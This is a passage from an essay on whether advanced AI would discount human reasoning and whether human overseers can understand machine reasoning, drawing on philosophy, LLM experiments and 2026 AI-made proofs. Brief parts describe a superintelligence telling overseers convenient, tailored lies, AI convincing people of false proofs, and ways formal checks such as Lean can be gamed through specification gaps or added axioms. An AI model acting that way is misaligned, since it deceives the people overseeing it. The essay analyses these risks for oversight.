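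The servants either stay within the ants' concepts and withhold most of the help they could give, or go beyond those concepts and make the decisions for the ants. People would have a milder version of this problem because their concepts are more general. "A cure for this infection" covers drugs that nobody has thought of yet, and a patient can approve one based on trial results without understanding its chemistry. The information-only rule would therefore deprive people of less help than it did the ants. The last two memoirs are harder to dismiss, since a superintelligence may have options that no human concept fits well.

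Conitzer suspects that many researchers who work on controlling superintelligent AI imagine a smaller gap between machines and people. One possibility is a machine that is far better than people at some things and worse at others, which he finds more realistic than one that is slightly better at everything. Another is a machine with a far greater intellect but no access to what it is like to be human. It would still need that information from people, even if it had a low opinion of their reasoning.

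In the memoirs, the servants' view of the ants' abilities also doesn't determine how they treat them. The servants in the sixth memoir know that ants can't understand what a planet is, yet they devote a galaxy to them. The servants who run the anteater farms have much the same view of the ants' abilities but do them great harm.

### Would better reasoning bring better treatment?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. A chess program, for example, scores the positions it could reach and picks the move that leads to the highest score. If a programmer changes it to pick the lowest instead, it finds terrible moves with the same skill. David Hume similarly thought that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not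 to decide what to want in the first place.

The best reply to the orthogonality thesis is that, although any combination of intelligence and goals is possible, this may tell us little about the machines people will build. Engineers do not pick a machine's goals at random. They develop a language model's abilities and tendencies together, using human writing and human approval, so its goals might come out fairly close to ours. This is a good answer to anyone who argues from orthogonality alone that a superintelligence will probably be hostile. But it relies on the training, so it does not refute the thesis, and intelligence by itself would still not guarantee that a machine treated people well.

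Immanuel Kant thought reason limits how we may treat others. On one modern reading of his argument, an agent that acts for reasons must regard its own capacity to choose goals as worth respecting. Other reasoners have the same capacity, so consistency requires the agent to respect theirs and never to use them merely as means. If Kant is right, a better reasoner should see this more clearly. A low opinion of human ability wouldn't matter much, because what counts is having the capacity, however poorly someone uses it.

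The best reply to Kant is that consistency requires less than he claims. If I have reason to pursue my goals because they are mine, then you have reason to pursue yours. It doesn't follow that I have any reason to help you, or even to keep out of your way. Two chess players can each accept that the other has reason to win and still try to beat them. A Kantian may answer that anyone who demands respect for their own goals appeals to a standard that protects other people as well. That is a strong argument against someone who makes such demands, but a powerful machine might never need to justify itself.

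Conitzer considers a related hope, that if there are moral facts, a superintelligence is more likely than we are to discover them. But it would still have to be motivated to act on them, and they might not favour us. He imagines, for example, that the right course is to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

It is safer to plan as if Kant was wrong. Engineers who train a machine to treat people well will have wasted some effort if he was right, but if they rely on his view and he was wrong, they will have a very capable machine with no particular reason to care about people.

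### Predicting what people will choose

Researchers can't test this on a superintelligence, but they have tested how language models judge people. Earlier models tended to overrate people's rationality. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict which of two gambles people would choose. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 50 per cent chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, which is more than a certain $5, though many people would take the $5.

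The study used 9,831 of these choices. People's decisions had a correlation of 0.48 with choosing the option with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before predicting people's decisions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value and only 0.61 with the actual decisions. Its predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's actual decisions than its predictions for people were.

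The models may have learned to overestimate how rational people are from text that editors had already cleared of many mistakes. People also overestimate how rational one another's choices are. But GPT-4o was not consistent. When it answered without writing out its reasoning, the correlation between its answers and expected value fell from 0.94 to 0.28.

### The guessing game

For three decades, economists have used a game that measures more directly how much reasoning a player expects of others. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If naive players average 50, the best guess is about 33.3. If everyone works that out, the best guess is two thirds of 33.3, or 22.2, and at the next level it is 14.8. After *k* levels the guess is 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which tends to 0. Zero is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that if everyone chooses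 it, nobody can do better by switching. In a large group, a player who guesses 20 probably expects the others to average about 30.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave this game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each played 50 times against "humans", 50 against "other AI models" and 50 against "AI models like you". Kim classed 21 models as self-aware because they guessed lower against AIs than against humans, and no higher against models like themselves than against other AIs. The typical guess among the 21 was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. GPT-5 guessed about 22 against humans and 0 against AIs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed 20 against humans, 9 against other AIs and 7.5 against models like itself. Kim concluded that these models rank themselves as the most rational, other AIs next and humans last.

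All 21 models guessed lower against AIs than against humans, but Kim had selected them for doing so. The evidence that they rank themselves above other AIs is weaker. Only 8 of the 21 had a lower median guess against models like themselves than against other AIs, and the average difference across all 21 was 1.15 points. Predictability could also explain this difference, because a player facing near-copies of itself can expect them to reason as it does. That makes the equilibrium an obvious choice even for a player that doesn't think highly of itself.

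A guess of 20 against humans doesn't show contempt either, because it was close to what it took to beat students in an earlier experiment. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that students playing in groups of 18 averaged 29, while professionals averaged 19. Two thirds of those averages is about 19 for the students and 13 for the professionals.

The models that guessed 0 were about right on people but may have overrated other machines. Averaging Kim's results for all 28 models gives a mean guess of 8.6 against other AIs, so the winning number in a game among them would have been about 5.8. Several Claude models that typically guessed between 5 and 9 would have beaten the models that guessed 0.

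People also change their guesses when they play against machines. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played in groups of three for money. Their average guess was 29 against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0 rose from 4 to 15 per cent. The 11 students who chose 0 against the chatbots gave different reasons. Six said they expected the chatbots to reason their way to 0, while four said they expected them to cooperate and share the prize.

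Both chatbots had chosen 50. Any guess below 50 beat them, so students won whether they predicted the chatbots' choice correctly or chose 0 because the chatbots seemed brilliant. Practice may also explain part of the drop from 29 to 23, since everyone played against people first. The difference in averages was no longer statistically significant after excluding the one session in which students played this version of the game before any other.

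Alekseenko and colleagues tested five models from 2024 in 16 versions of the game and found that the models, too, typically adjusted their guesses to how skilled the human opponents sounded, so they had no single estimate for "humans". Some of the adjustment may have been role-play, because the prompt also told each model that it had the same skills as its opponents. Most of the models guessed lower than people had, but all of them failed to play the two-player version correctly. With two players the lower number always wins, so 0 can't lose. In an earlier experiment, 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of people at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0.

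Kim's results are therefore weak evidence of a settled attitude. An attitude should hold across different tasks and wordings, but Kim tested only one game with one set of prompts. The exact wording is also unclear. The printed prompts refer to "other AI models", but the results describe the opponents as "advanced", a word that would itself lead to lower guesses. Kim acknowledges that the ranking may depend on the phrasing. He also warns that such models may discount what people tell them, but the game did not measure that.

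The "self-aware" label is also doubtful. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests covering 15 cognitive functions, rates the best models above the human average for overall awareness but finds most models substantially weaker than people in self-awareness. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Kim's experiment with models released in 2026.

### A preference for machine-written text

A model can put people at a disadvantage without rating them. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. The models then chose between a human description and a machine one, without being told who had written each. When GPT-4 had written the machine version, the models chose it 89 per cent of the time for products, 78 per cent for papers and 70 per cent for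 films. People chose it 36, 61 and 58 per cent of the time. These human figures come from only 13 people, and the gap disappeared for film summaries written by the older GPT-3.5.

The models might have been favouring their own writing. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) checked this using the 21,828 valid choices in the original data. On average, a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than its general preferences and the text's general appeal would predict, which could be due to chance. The five models shared a preference for machine-written prose. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but his figures come from public data.

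Even this preference was inconsistent. In the runs that recorded which description came first, swapping the two descriptions typically reversed the choice for about 40 per cent of the items. The effect on people could still be serious if models like these did the shopping, because sellers who wrote their own advertisements would lose business to those who used a chatbot. This would happen even though no model had formed any opinion of the sellers.

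Asking a model directly how it would treat people may not reveal much either. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, such as whether they would lie under pressure. A model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour just as well as its answers about itself. A model that says it respects human judgement may only be giving a somewhat flattering description of how AI assistants usually behave.

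## Is there reasoning that no human could ever follow?

A machine might rate human reasoning low because people are slow and forgetful. It would have a better reason if people could never understand some of its thoughts, however long they studied and whatever equipment they used. Philosophers disagree about whether such thoughts could exist, and most of that debate predates language models.

### Deutsch's argument from universality

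Deutsch argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that no such reasoning exists. He starts with the point from Turing's radio talk that one computer can do the work of any other. Turing had proved this in 1936, using an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. Newer computers are faster, but none has calculated anything that Turing's machine couldn't, given enough tape and time.

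A person with a pencil and paper can do everything Turing's machine does. They can read a symbol, look up the rule and write the next symbol. So they could in principle do any computation that a superintelligence does, though perhaps very slowly.

Deutsch then turns from computing to explaining, and asks what could let a more intelligent mind understand something people never could. If it has only more speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with paper. If it has something else, part of the world has no explanation of the ordinary kind, and he thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural. He concludes that a machine could think faster than people but could not think anything they could never understand.

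This argument needs an explanation of why chimpanzees differ from people. Deutsch thinks a small improvement can turn a limited system into a universal one. Roman numerals, for example, need new symbols as numbers get larger, while ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write every whole number. The Independent's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* summarises his view that animals have limited, genetically programmed repertoires and that people are universal problem solvers. A review in Philosophy Now describes the reach of good explanations, on this view, as unbounded. If people are already universal, a superintelligence has no higher level to reach.

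### The case for closure

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch quotes this suggestion and rejects it. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the science journalist John Horgan sides with Rees. He argues that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes.

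The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which have natural answers that are permanently out of our reach. A rat can learn many mazes, but never one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered junction, because it cannot form the idea of a prime number. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), which criticises this view, Chomsky thinks that people do science using a "science forming faculty" that is part of their biology, and he considers it a truism that this faculty has limits.

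The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that every finite mind has built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be thoughts that we are "unequipped to think". His argument does not depend on evolution, so if it is right, it applies to machines as well. There would be thoughts that a superintelligence could not think, and people might understand some of them.

Colin McGinn, who coined the term "cognitive closure", gives the most detailed version. He thinks a truth could be closed to us without being especially complicated. He conjectures that people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding laws for how the parts combine. This works for clocks and chemical reactions, but he thinks it fails for consciousness. On his view, a correct theory of how brains produce experience exists, and another kind of mind might find it easy, but people will never have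 it.

Chomsky and Fodor are probably right that a finite mind has some limits, but it is much harder to say where they are. A laptop also has a fixed structure, yet it can run any program that fits in its memory, so a fixed structure does not by itself rule out much. Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrials who studied human brains 40,000 years ago. These visitors might have concluded that a species adapted to slow speeds and weak gravity would never understand curved space-time, but physicists worked it out even though human biology has hardly changed since then.

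The story is a good answer to anyone who infers our limits from the conditions in which we evolved. It is weaker evidence that we have no limits, because the history of science records only ideas that people had, and a truth we could not conceive of would not appear in it.

### Having a theory without finding it intuitive

Boudry and colleagues think defenders of closure confuse two conditions. People lack representational access to part of the world if they can't develop an accurate theory of it. They lack imaginative access if they have the theory but can't get an intuitive feel for it.

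The tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, shows the difference between reasoning about a shape and picturing it. A square has 4 corners and a cube has 8, and each new dimension doubles the number, so a tesseract has 16. Four edges meet at each corner and each edge has two ends, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. Mathematicians can work out its faces and symmetries in the same way, though probably none of them can picture a tesseract as they picture a cube.

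Much of McGinn's evidence is only about what people can imagine. He describes how confused people feel when they try to understand how a brain could produce experience, but people have felt much the same about theories that turned out to be correct. For example, it once seemed absurd that the Earth moves, or that solid objects are mostly empty space.

Horgan uses quantum mechanics to argue that science is already reaching its limits. He says physicists accept the theory because it predicts the results of experiments with extraordinary accuracy, but most of them can't make sense of it. Deutsch says he can, but his explanation involves many parallel universes, and Horgan doubts that an explanation is much good if hardly anyone else finds it compelling.

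Boudry and colleagues reply that people acquire intuition gradually. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to calculate even trivial results, while an expert often knows roughly what answer to expect and can sense that a conclusion is wrong before being able to say why. The expert may never picture a quantum state, but can apply the theory to new problems, which is what grasping an idea requires.

Boudry and colleagues also object that arguments for closure usually concern one unaided brain. With instruments, people can detect ultraviolet light, and with computers they can model the climate. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. They therefore expect any limit to slow progress rather than stop it abruptly, with each advance slower and more expensive than the last. They think anyone who claims a problem is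 closed to us should have to show that no combination of tools and people could help.

That is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who claims to know that the answer will never come. But nobody could survey every tool that people might one day invent, so failing to meet the demand doesn't show that the problem is open. Collaboration also has a drawback for oversight, because if a thousand specialists each understand a thousandth of a machine's plan, nobody may be able to tell whether the whole plan is safe.

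### Running a program by hand

The weakest step in Deutsch's argument is the one from computing to explaining. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, the person gives fluent answers to questions in Chinese. Searle wanted to show that computers don't understand anything, which many philosophers dispute. But it is hard to deny that the person has carried out the whole computation without understanding the conversation.

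The same would happen to someone who worked through a language model by hand. A model with 100 billion adjustable settings needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word or part of a word. At one operation a second, without breaks, this would take about 6,300 years. The person would then know which word the model produced and that the computer had made no arithmetical mistakes, but would still have no idea why the model produced that word.

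Some of Searle's critics say that the person, the rulebook and the paper together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, that kind of understanding would not help an overseer. A safety inspector who has to approve a machine's plan, for example, needs to understand it personally.

Deutsch can answer that people are universal because they can invent explanations, criticise them and replace them with better ones without limit, not because they can follow rules. But then the universality of computers can't prove his conclusion, because a universal computer only has to run a program it is given, while a person has to come up with the explanation. His conclusion needs the further conjecture that human creativity has no limits of its own.

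This gap matters less if a machine has already found the explanation and can teach it, because learning an idea is usually much easier than inventing it. Most people who understand calculus, for example, could never have invented it.

Deutsch's argument shows that a person could carry out any elementary step that a machine can. People could therefore in principle check every line of a machine's mathematical proof, but the argument doesn't show that they would then see why the result was true. The machine-made proofs of 2026 are a practical test of how much people can do beyond checking.

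### Too long to read, or too much to hold in mind

The condition "given enough time and memory" is also a problem, because people don't have enough of either. A life of 80 years lasts about 2.5 billion seconds. Checking an argument with a trillion steps, at one second per step, would take about 400 such lifetimes without sleep.

Some proofs are already too long to read. In 2016, three computer scientists used a computer to prove a result about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 where *a*² + *b*² = *c*². However you colour the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, at least one triple will be all one colour. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and reading that much text at 25 characters a second would take roughly 250,000 years. People understand the method, which was to divide the problem into a vast number of cases and rule out each one. But nobody has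 a short explanation of why the limit is 7,825, and there may not be one.

Working memory, which holds what someone is thinking about at the moment, sets a different kind of limit. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the traditional figure of about seven items. In 2001, the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued that the real capacity is about four chunks when people can't rehearse or group the items.

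Writing things down helps people store more, but may not help them consider more at once. In 2005, the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret bar charts of statistical interactions. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a drug helps young patients more than old ones. In a three-way interaction, that difference depends on something else, such as the dose. People were much slower and less accurate on four-way problems than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way problem. They had the charts in front of them, so they weren't simply forgetting the data.

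Halford's team chose problems that are hard to break into smaller ones. People usually get round the limit by grouping items into chunks. A chess master sees a castled king and the pawns in front of it as one unit. If a person can hold four chunks, and each stands for four smaller ones, they can deal with 16 items. Ten levels of grouping would cover 4¹⁰ items, just over a million. People can therefore understand a very large structure one level at a time, provided it can be divided this way.

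Grouping might not simplify some structures. If an outcome depended on 20 yes-or-no factors and followed no pattern, the shortest full account would be a table with 2²⁰ entries, or about a million. A machine with enough memory could use the whole table at once, but a person could only look up one entry at a time.

### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) argues that a large enough difference in capacity has the same effect as a difference in kind. Every agent has a limit, *B*, on how complex a change it can take in at one step, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that describes the change. To understand a machine's move, people have to break it into steps that are each below the human limit. If no such series of steps exists, they can confirm that the move worked but never know why, which Li calls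 "Check-but-never-Know".

Li postulates this limit without measuring it, and the derivation from physics doesn't match what people find difficult. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so a brain running on 20 watts could erase up to about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second before heat became the obstacle. Heat can't be why people fail at a five-way interaction, which involves only 32 combinations, so the reason must lie in how the brain works.

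Li's main example is also doubtful. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, experts at first thought the program's 37th move was a mistake. Li says it later proved decisive, so the experts came to see at least part of what the move achieved.

The idea is more plausible without the physics. Reasoning is closed to an overseer in practice if the shortest explanation takes longer to learn than the time available. A regulator who has to approve a plan by Friday can't follow it if it takes ten years to understand, even though a patient student eventually could. This kind of closure depends on the deadline and the available teachers, so people can reduce it, unlike the kind McGinn describes.

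### Alien concepts

A machine will have some concepts that people lack, which could also make its reasoning hard to follow. This is a practical concern for interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks to explain their outputs. People may be able to learn many of the concepts they lack with effort, just as children learn about negative numbers. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) reserve the term "alien concepts" for those that nobody could translate into human terms.

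Interpretability may be impossible if alien concepts play an important part in what a network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything that is important to the behaviour of an intelligence in a suitable class. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations and tools to extend their memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to Deutsch's universality and present it as a conjecture, leaving others to define the suitable class and to prove or refute the principle. They argue that interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form is true. This makes the principle worth investigating, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true.

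Their account of how networks learn offers some support. A network that does well on new examples must have found regularities in its training data, and anything regular has a description shorter than the data. A network trained on random data may memorise it but can't generalise. So a successful network contains something for people to find. But a description that is short in one set of concepts can be very long in another. For example, a physicist can say "entropy" to express an idea that would take someone else a course of lectures to explain.

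Even if the weak form is true, overseers could still have a problem. If people understood 99.9 per cent of the million decisions a machine made each day, they would not understand the other thousand, and the dangerous ones could be among them.

### Could some decisions be impossible to explain?

Yampolskiy claims that some decisions of a superintelligence could not be explained even in principle. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both fully accurate and comprehensible. He also argues that some fully accurate explanations would be incomprehensible, meaning that no human could completely understand them.

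In his example, a neural network decides whether to approve a loan based on a hundred facts about the applicant. A complete account would list every fact and every weight in the network, but nobody would understand the decision from it. A short account that gave only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. But the applicant may have a narrower question, such as whether the bank would have approved the loan if they earned £5,000 more. The bank can run the network again with the higher income and give a short, completely accurate answer.

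Yampolskiy's general argument comes from data compression. He thinks a useful explanation has to be simpler than the full model without losing any relevant information. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter code. The same is true at every length, which means some strings can't be shortened without loss.

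The counting argument doesn't show that any of a superintelligence's decisions are like those strings. Those strings resist compression because they have no pattern, while a machine that succeeds in the world does so largely by finding patterns. Some of its decisions may still have no short explanation, but we can't use the argument to work out which ones or how many.

An explanation also shouldn't have to be completely accurate. Newton explained the Earth's orbit while ignoring nearly everything on the Earth. Yampolskiy accepts that people can't fully explain their own decisions either, for example when they recognise a face. If so, failing his test does not make a machine harder to oversee than a human colleague.

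Yampolskiy also treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that if a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list, then some truths can't be proved within it. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions are fundamentally unexplainable. But Gödel's theorem limits what anyone can prove within such a system, including the machine. If the machine based its decision on a proof, that proof exists. If it relied on something weaker, such as a pattern in past cases, it could cite the pattern.

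Gödel's theorem does not set a special limit on human understanding either. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, points out that the theorem applies to actual human thinking only if people never make mistakes and reason solely by formal rules. Psychological experiments contradict both assumptions. Charlesworth looks for a limit on real minds in a different way.

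Yampolskiy's remaining argument is that people aren't intelligent enough. He predicts a barrier at any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. But IQ scores compare people with one another, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a concept to require 250. He also concedes that people might in theory comprehend a superintelligence if they had infinite time, though he thinks they would fail in practice. His view of what is possible in principle is therefore close to Deutsch's.

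His practical warning is more convincing. People often simplify when explaining something difficult to a child, and sometimes tell a convenient lie. A superintelligence could do the same to us and tailor the lie to each listener. Anyone who relies on its simplified explanations needs some way to check what it has left out.

### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

Yampolskiy considers an explanation ideal if it proves that a decision was correct. For example, a chess program might sacrifice its queen, which looks like a blunder, and then show that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has only one legal reply each time, the explanation is a single sequence that a club player could follow, but with three replies each time it has 3¹¹, or 177,147, sequences. Even when the explanation is short, most players would not have predicted the sacrifice.

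*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, generalises from such cases to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where a less intelligent agent can't predict a more intelligent agent's exact moves. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play chess as well as it does by making those moves yourself. But you can still be confident that it will win. Being confident of the result but unsure of the steps is called Vingean uncertainty.

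Uncertainty about a smarter player's moves differs from ordinary ignorance. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a 5 per cent chance. You would make the same forecast for an opponent who chose moves by rolling a 20-sided die, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the die roller. A strange move by Deep Blue probably has an advantage you missed, while a strange move chosen by the die is probably a mistake.

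The principle assumes you have no help from a machine. A reader of the Arbital entry asks whether you could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. You could, given enough time, but you might learn as little about chess as the person in Searle's room learns about Chinese.

Expecting a good result also requires knowing the stronger player's goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had written the program. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the more general problem, which researchers call Vingean reflection. An agent must be able to trust its future self to use its intelligence to pursue the same goals, without predicting exactly what that self will do. Mathematical results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good-enough result.

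A plan can be so unfamiliar that people wouldn't recognise it as good even if they saw it beforehand. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They might understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them because they don't know the facts that make it work. A related entry, *strong uncontainability*, suggests that nobody in the tenth century could have verified in advance today's best solutions to most real-world problems.

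But in the air conditioner example, nobody runs the machine or explains it. Once someone switched it on, the owner of the house could check that the room got colder. With some physics lessons, they could also follow the explanation that a fluid absorbs heat indoors as it evaporates and releases it outdoors as it condenses. So even if people can't predict a machine's reasoning, they might still be able to understand it afterwards.

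Understanding a plan afterwards is enough when trying it is harmless, as with the air conditioner. If the machine proposed a plan that nobody could undo, people would need the physics lessons before they carried it out.

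## What did the machine-made proofs of 2026 show about human understanding?

People can often come to understand an unfamiliar idea, but only if someone explains it in a form they can learn. In 2026, language models found, or helped to find, proofs of three famous mathematical results. Mathematicians then tried to learn from these proofs, which people had failed to find on their own, and got much further with some than with others.

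### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many times the same distance can occur among *n* points in a plane. His best arrangement was a square grid. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so every point far enough from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances 1. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give each point more points at the same distance, and the total number of unit distances is about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) for some constant *c*. The extra exponent, *c*/log log *n*, shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the extra exponent above a fixed positive number.

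In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an arrangement of points that disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The same day, nine mathematicians published a simplified proof and their reflections on it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Erdős had taken larger and larger regions of one number system. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and used an endless series of number systems with more and more dimensions, projecting the points onto the plane.

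Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people had probably missed this. The natural way to generalise the grid is to take larger regions of some other fixed number system, but every such system gives Erdős's result again, and nothing about that suggests that a series of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited dimension and failed. He had also thought of letting the dimension grow, but found this "very scary" because it is hard to keep track of everything that changes.

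The mathematicians soon improved on the model's proof. It had used many prime numbers at once, and Sawin noticed that one was enough. The argument now takes a few pages, and Victor Wang estimates that it requires one or two semesters of graduate-level algebraic number theory as background.

They could also use the idea. The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, which disproves the conjecture but is so close to 1 that *n* would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the extra factor reached 2. Sawin found a version with an exponent of 1.014114, as Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. With that exponent, the factor reaches 2 when *n* has 22 digits. Sawin also tried the method on two related problems and found serious obstacles in both. He understood the idea well enough to improve it and to say where it would probably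 fail.

This proof may have been unusually easy to understand. Arul Shankar calls it a very "human" proof, though extremely ingenious. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. Nobody can test that now, but the group understood the proof quickly, which suggests the ideas were within their reach.

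Timothy Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of such a proof by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints amount to *k* yes-or-no choices, there are 2^*k* possible lists, so 10 choices give about a thousand lists and 30 give about a billion. He guesses that the unit distance proof needed a fairly short list, starting with the hint to look for a counterexample. A short list can still be very hard to find when nearly everyone believes the conjecture, but the proof is easy to teach once found.

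Gowers, one of the best-known mathematicians alive, also says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail, so even this proof was clear only to people with the right training. Thomas Bloom asks whether it taught mathematicians something new about the problem, and answers with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that deep number theory is more relevant to such questions than they had suspected, but it gave them no powerful new tools in geometry.

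### How Lean checks a proof

Wood warns that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. The best protection against this is a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, in which a small program called the kernel can check every step.

The author states the theorem precisely, then writes the proof. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and its kernel checks that each one follows from the definitions, the axioms or earlier results. For example, in the proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², the kernel would check the starting case and the step from *n* to *n* + 1. An author can skip a step by typing "sorry", but Lean records the gap, so nobody has to take the missing step on trust.

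The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people had in mind. Suppose someone wants to prove a claim about whole numbers between 3 and 5 but types "greater than 5 and less than 3" by mistake. No such numbers exist, so any claim about all of them is true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. This is a specification gap, a difference between what the program checked and what people meant it to check.

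Extra axioms can also cause trouble, because an author who adds the conclusion as an axiom can prove it in one line. Users in an archived Lean Zulip chat suggest checking a doubtful proof for changed statements and added axioms. One recommends stating the target theorem in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, so that anyone can compare it with the theorem in the proof.

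### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can break down in finite time. The company released a written proof and a Lean proof.

*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) reports that the written proof is 166 pages long and that OpenAI took 17 hours to verify the result in Lean. An old rule of thumb allows 40 hours to formalise a page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work. The factor of 20 is a guess, but the saving would be enormous even if it were 2.

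Mathematicians did not gain understanding at the same rate. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) describes a warning that the mathematician Terence Tao published on 3 September, using this problem as his example. He warned that a company might solve it through an enormous private automated search while adding almost nothing to mathematics. Five days later, people were arguing about whether that had happened. The European Mathematical Society (2026) objected that the model was internal to OpenAI, so most mathematicians could not use it.

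Another weakness of the written proof as a source of understanding is that it does not match the Lean proof, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They first show how such a mismatch can arise, using the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong, because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 while the original expression gives 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. The kernel accepted the Lean proof even though the proof the model had been given was wrong.

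In OpenAI's written proof, one lemma bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function, which measure how sharply it changes, using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in Lean requires the first *m* + 5, so the Lean proof confirms only a weaker lemma. In a later passage about pressure, the two proofs reach different bounds by different methods.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. The weaker lemma was evidently enough to prove it. But a reader who can't follow a step in the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked that step. The mismatch therefore hinders people only a little in checking the result, but much more in following the argument and understanding why it works.

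The three also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving all the ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This limit applies to a method that has to work for every text, so people can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as the three did. GPT-6 Astra pointed out each of the two mismatches in about three minutes, but confirming them by hand was slow and delicate.

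Authors can at least be open about the problem. A November paper on a related fluid equation, *Quantitative global regularity for Navier--Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), comes with a written proof, a formal proof, and a warning that the formal proof follows the written one at some steps and departs from it at others.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero. It matters because of what it implies about prime numbers. A standard formula gives an estimate of about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in such estimates grows only slightly faster than the square root of the upper limit, which for a million is 1,000.

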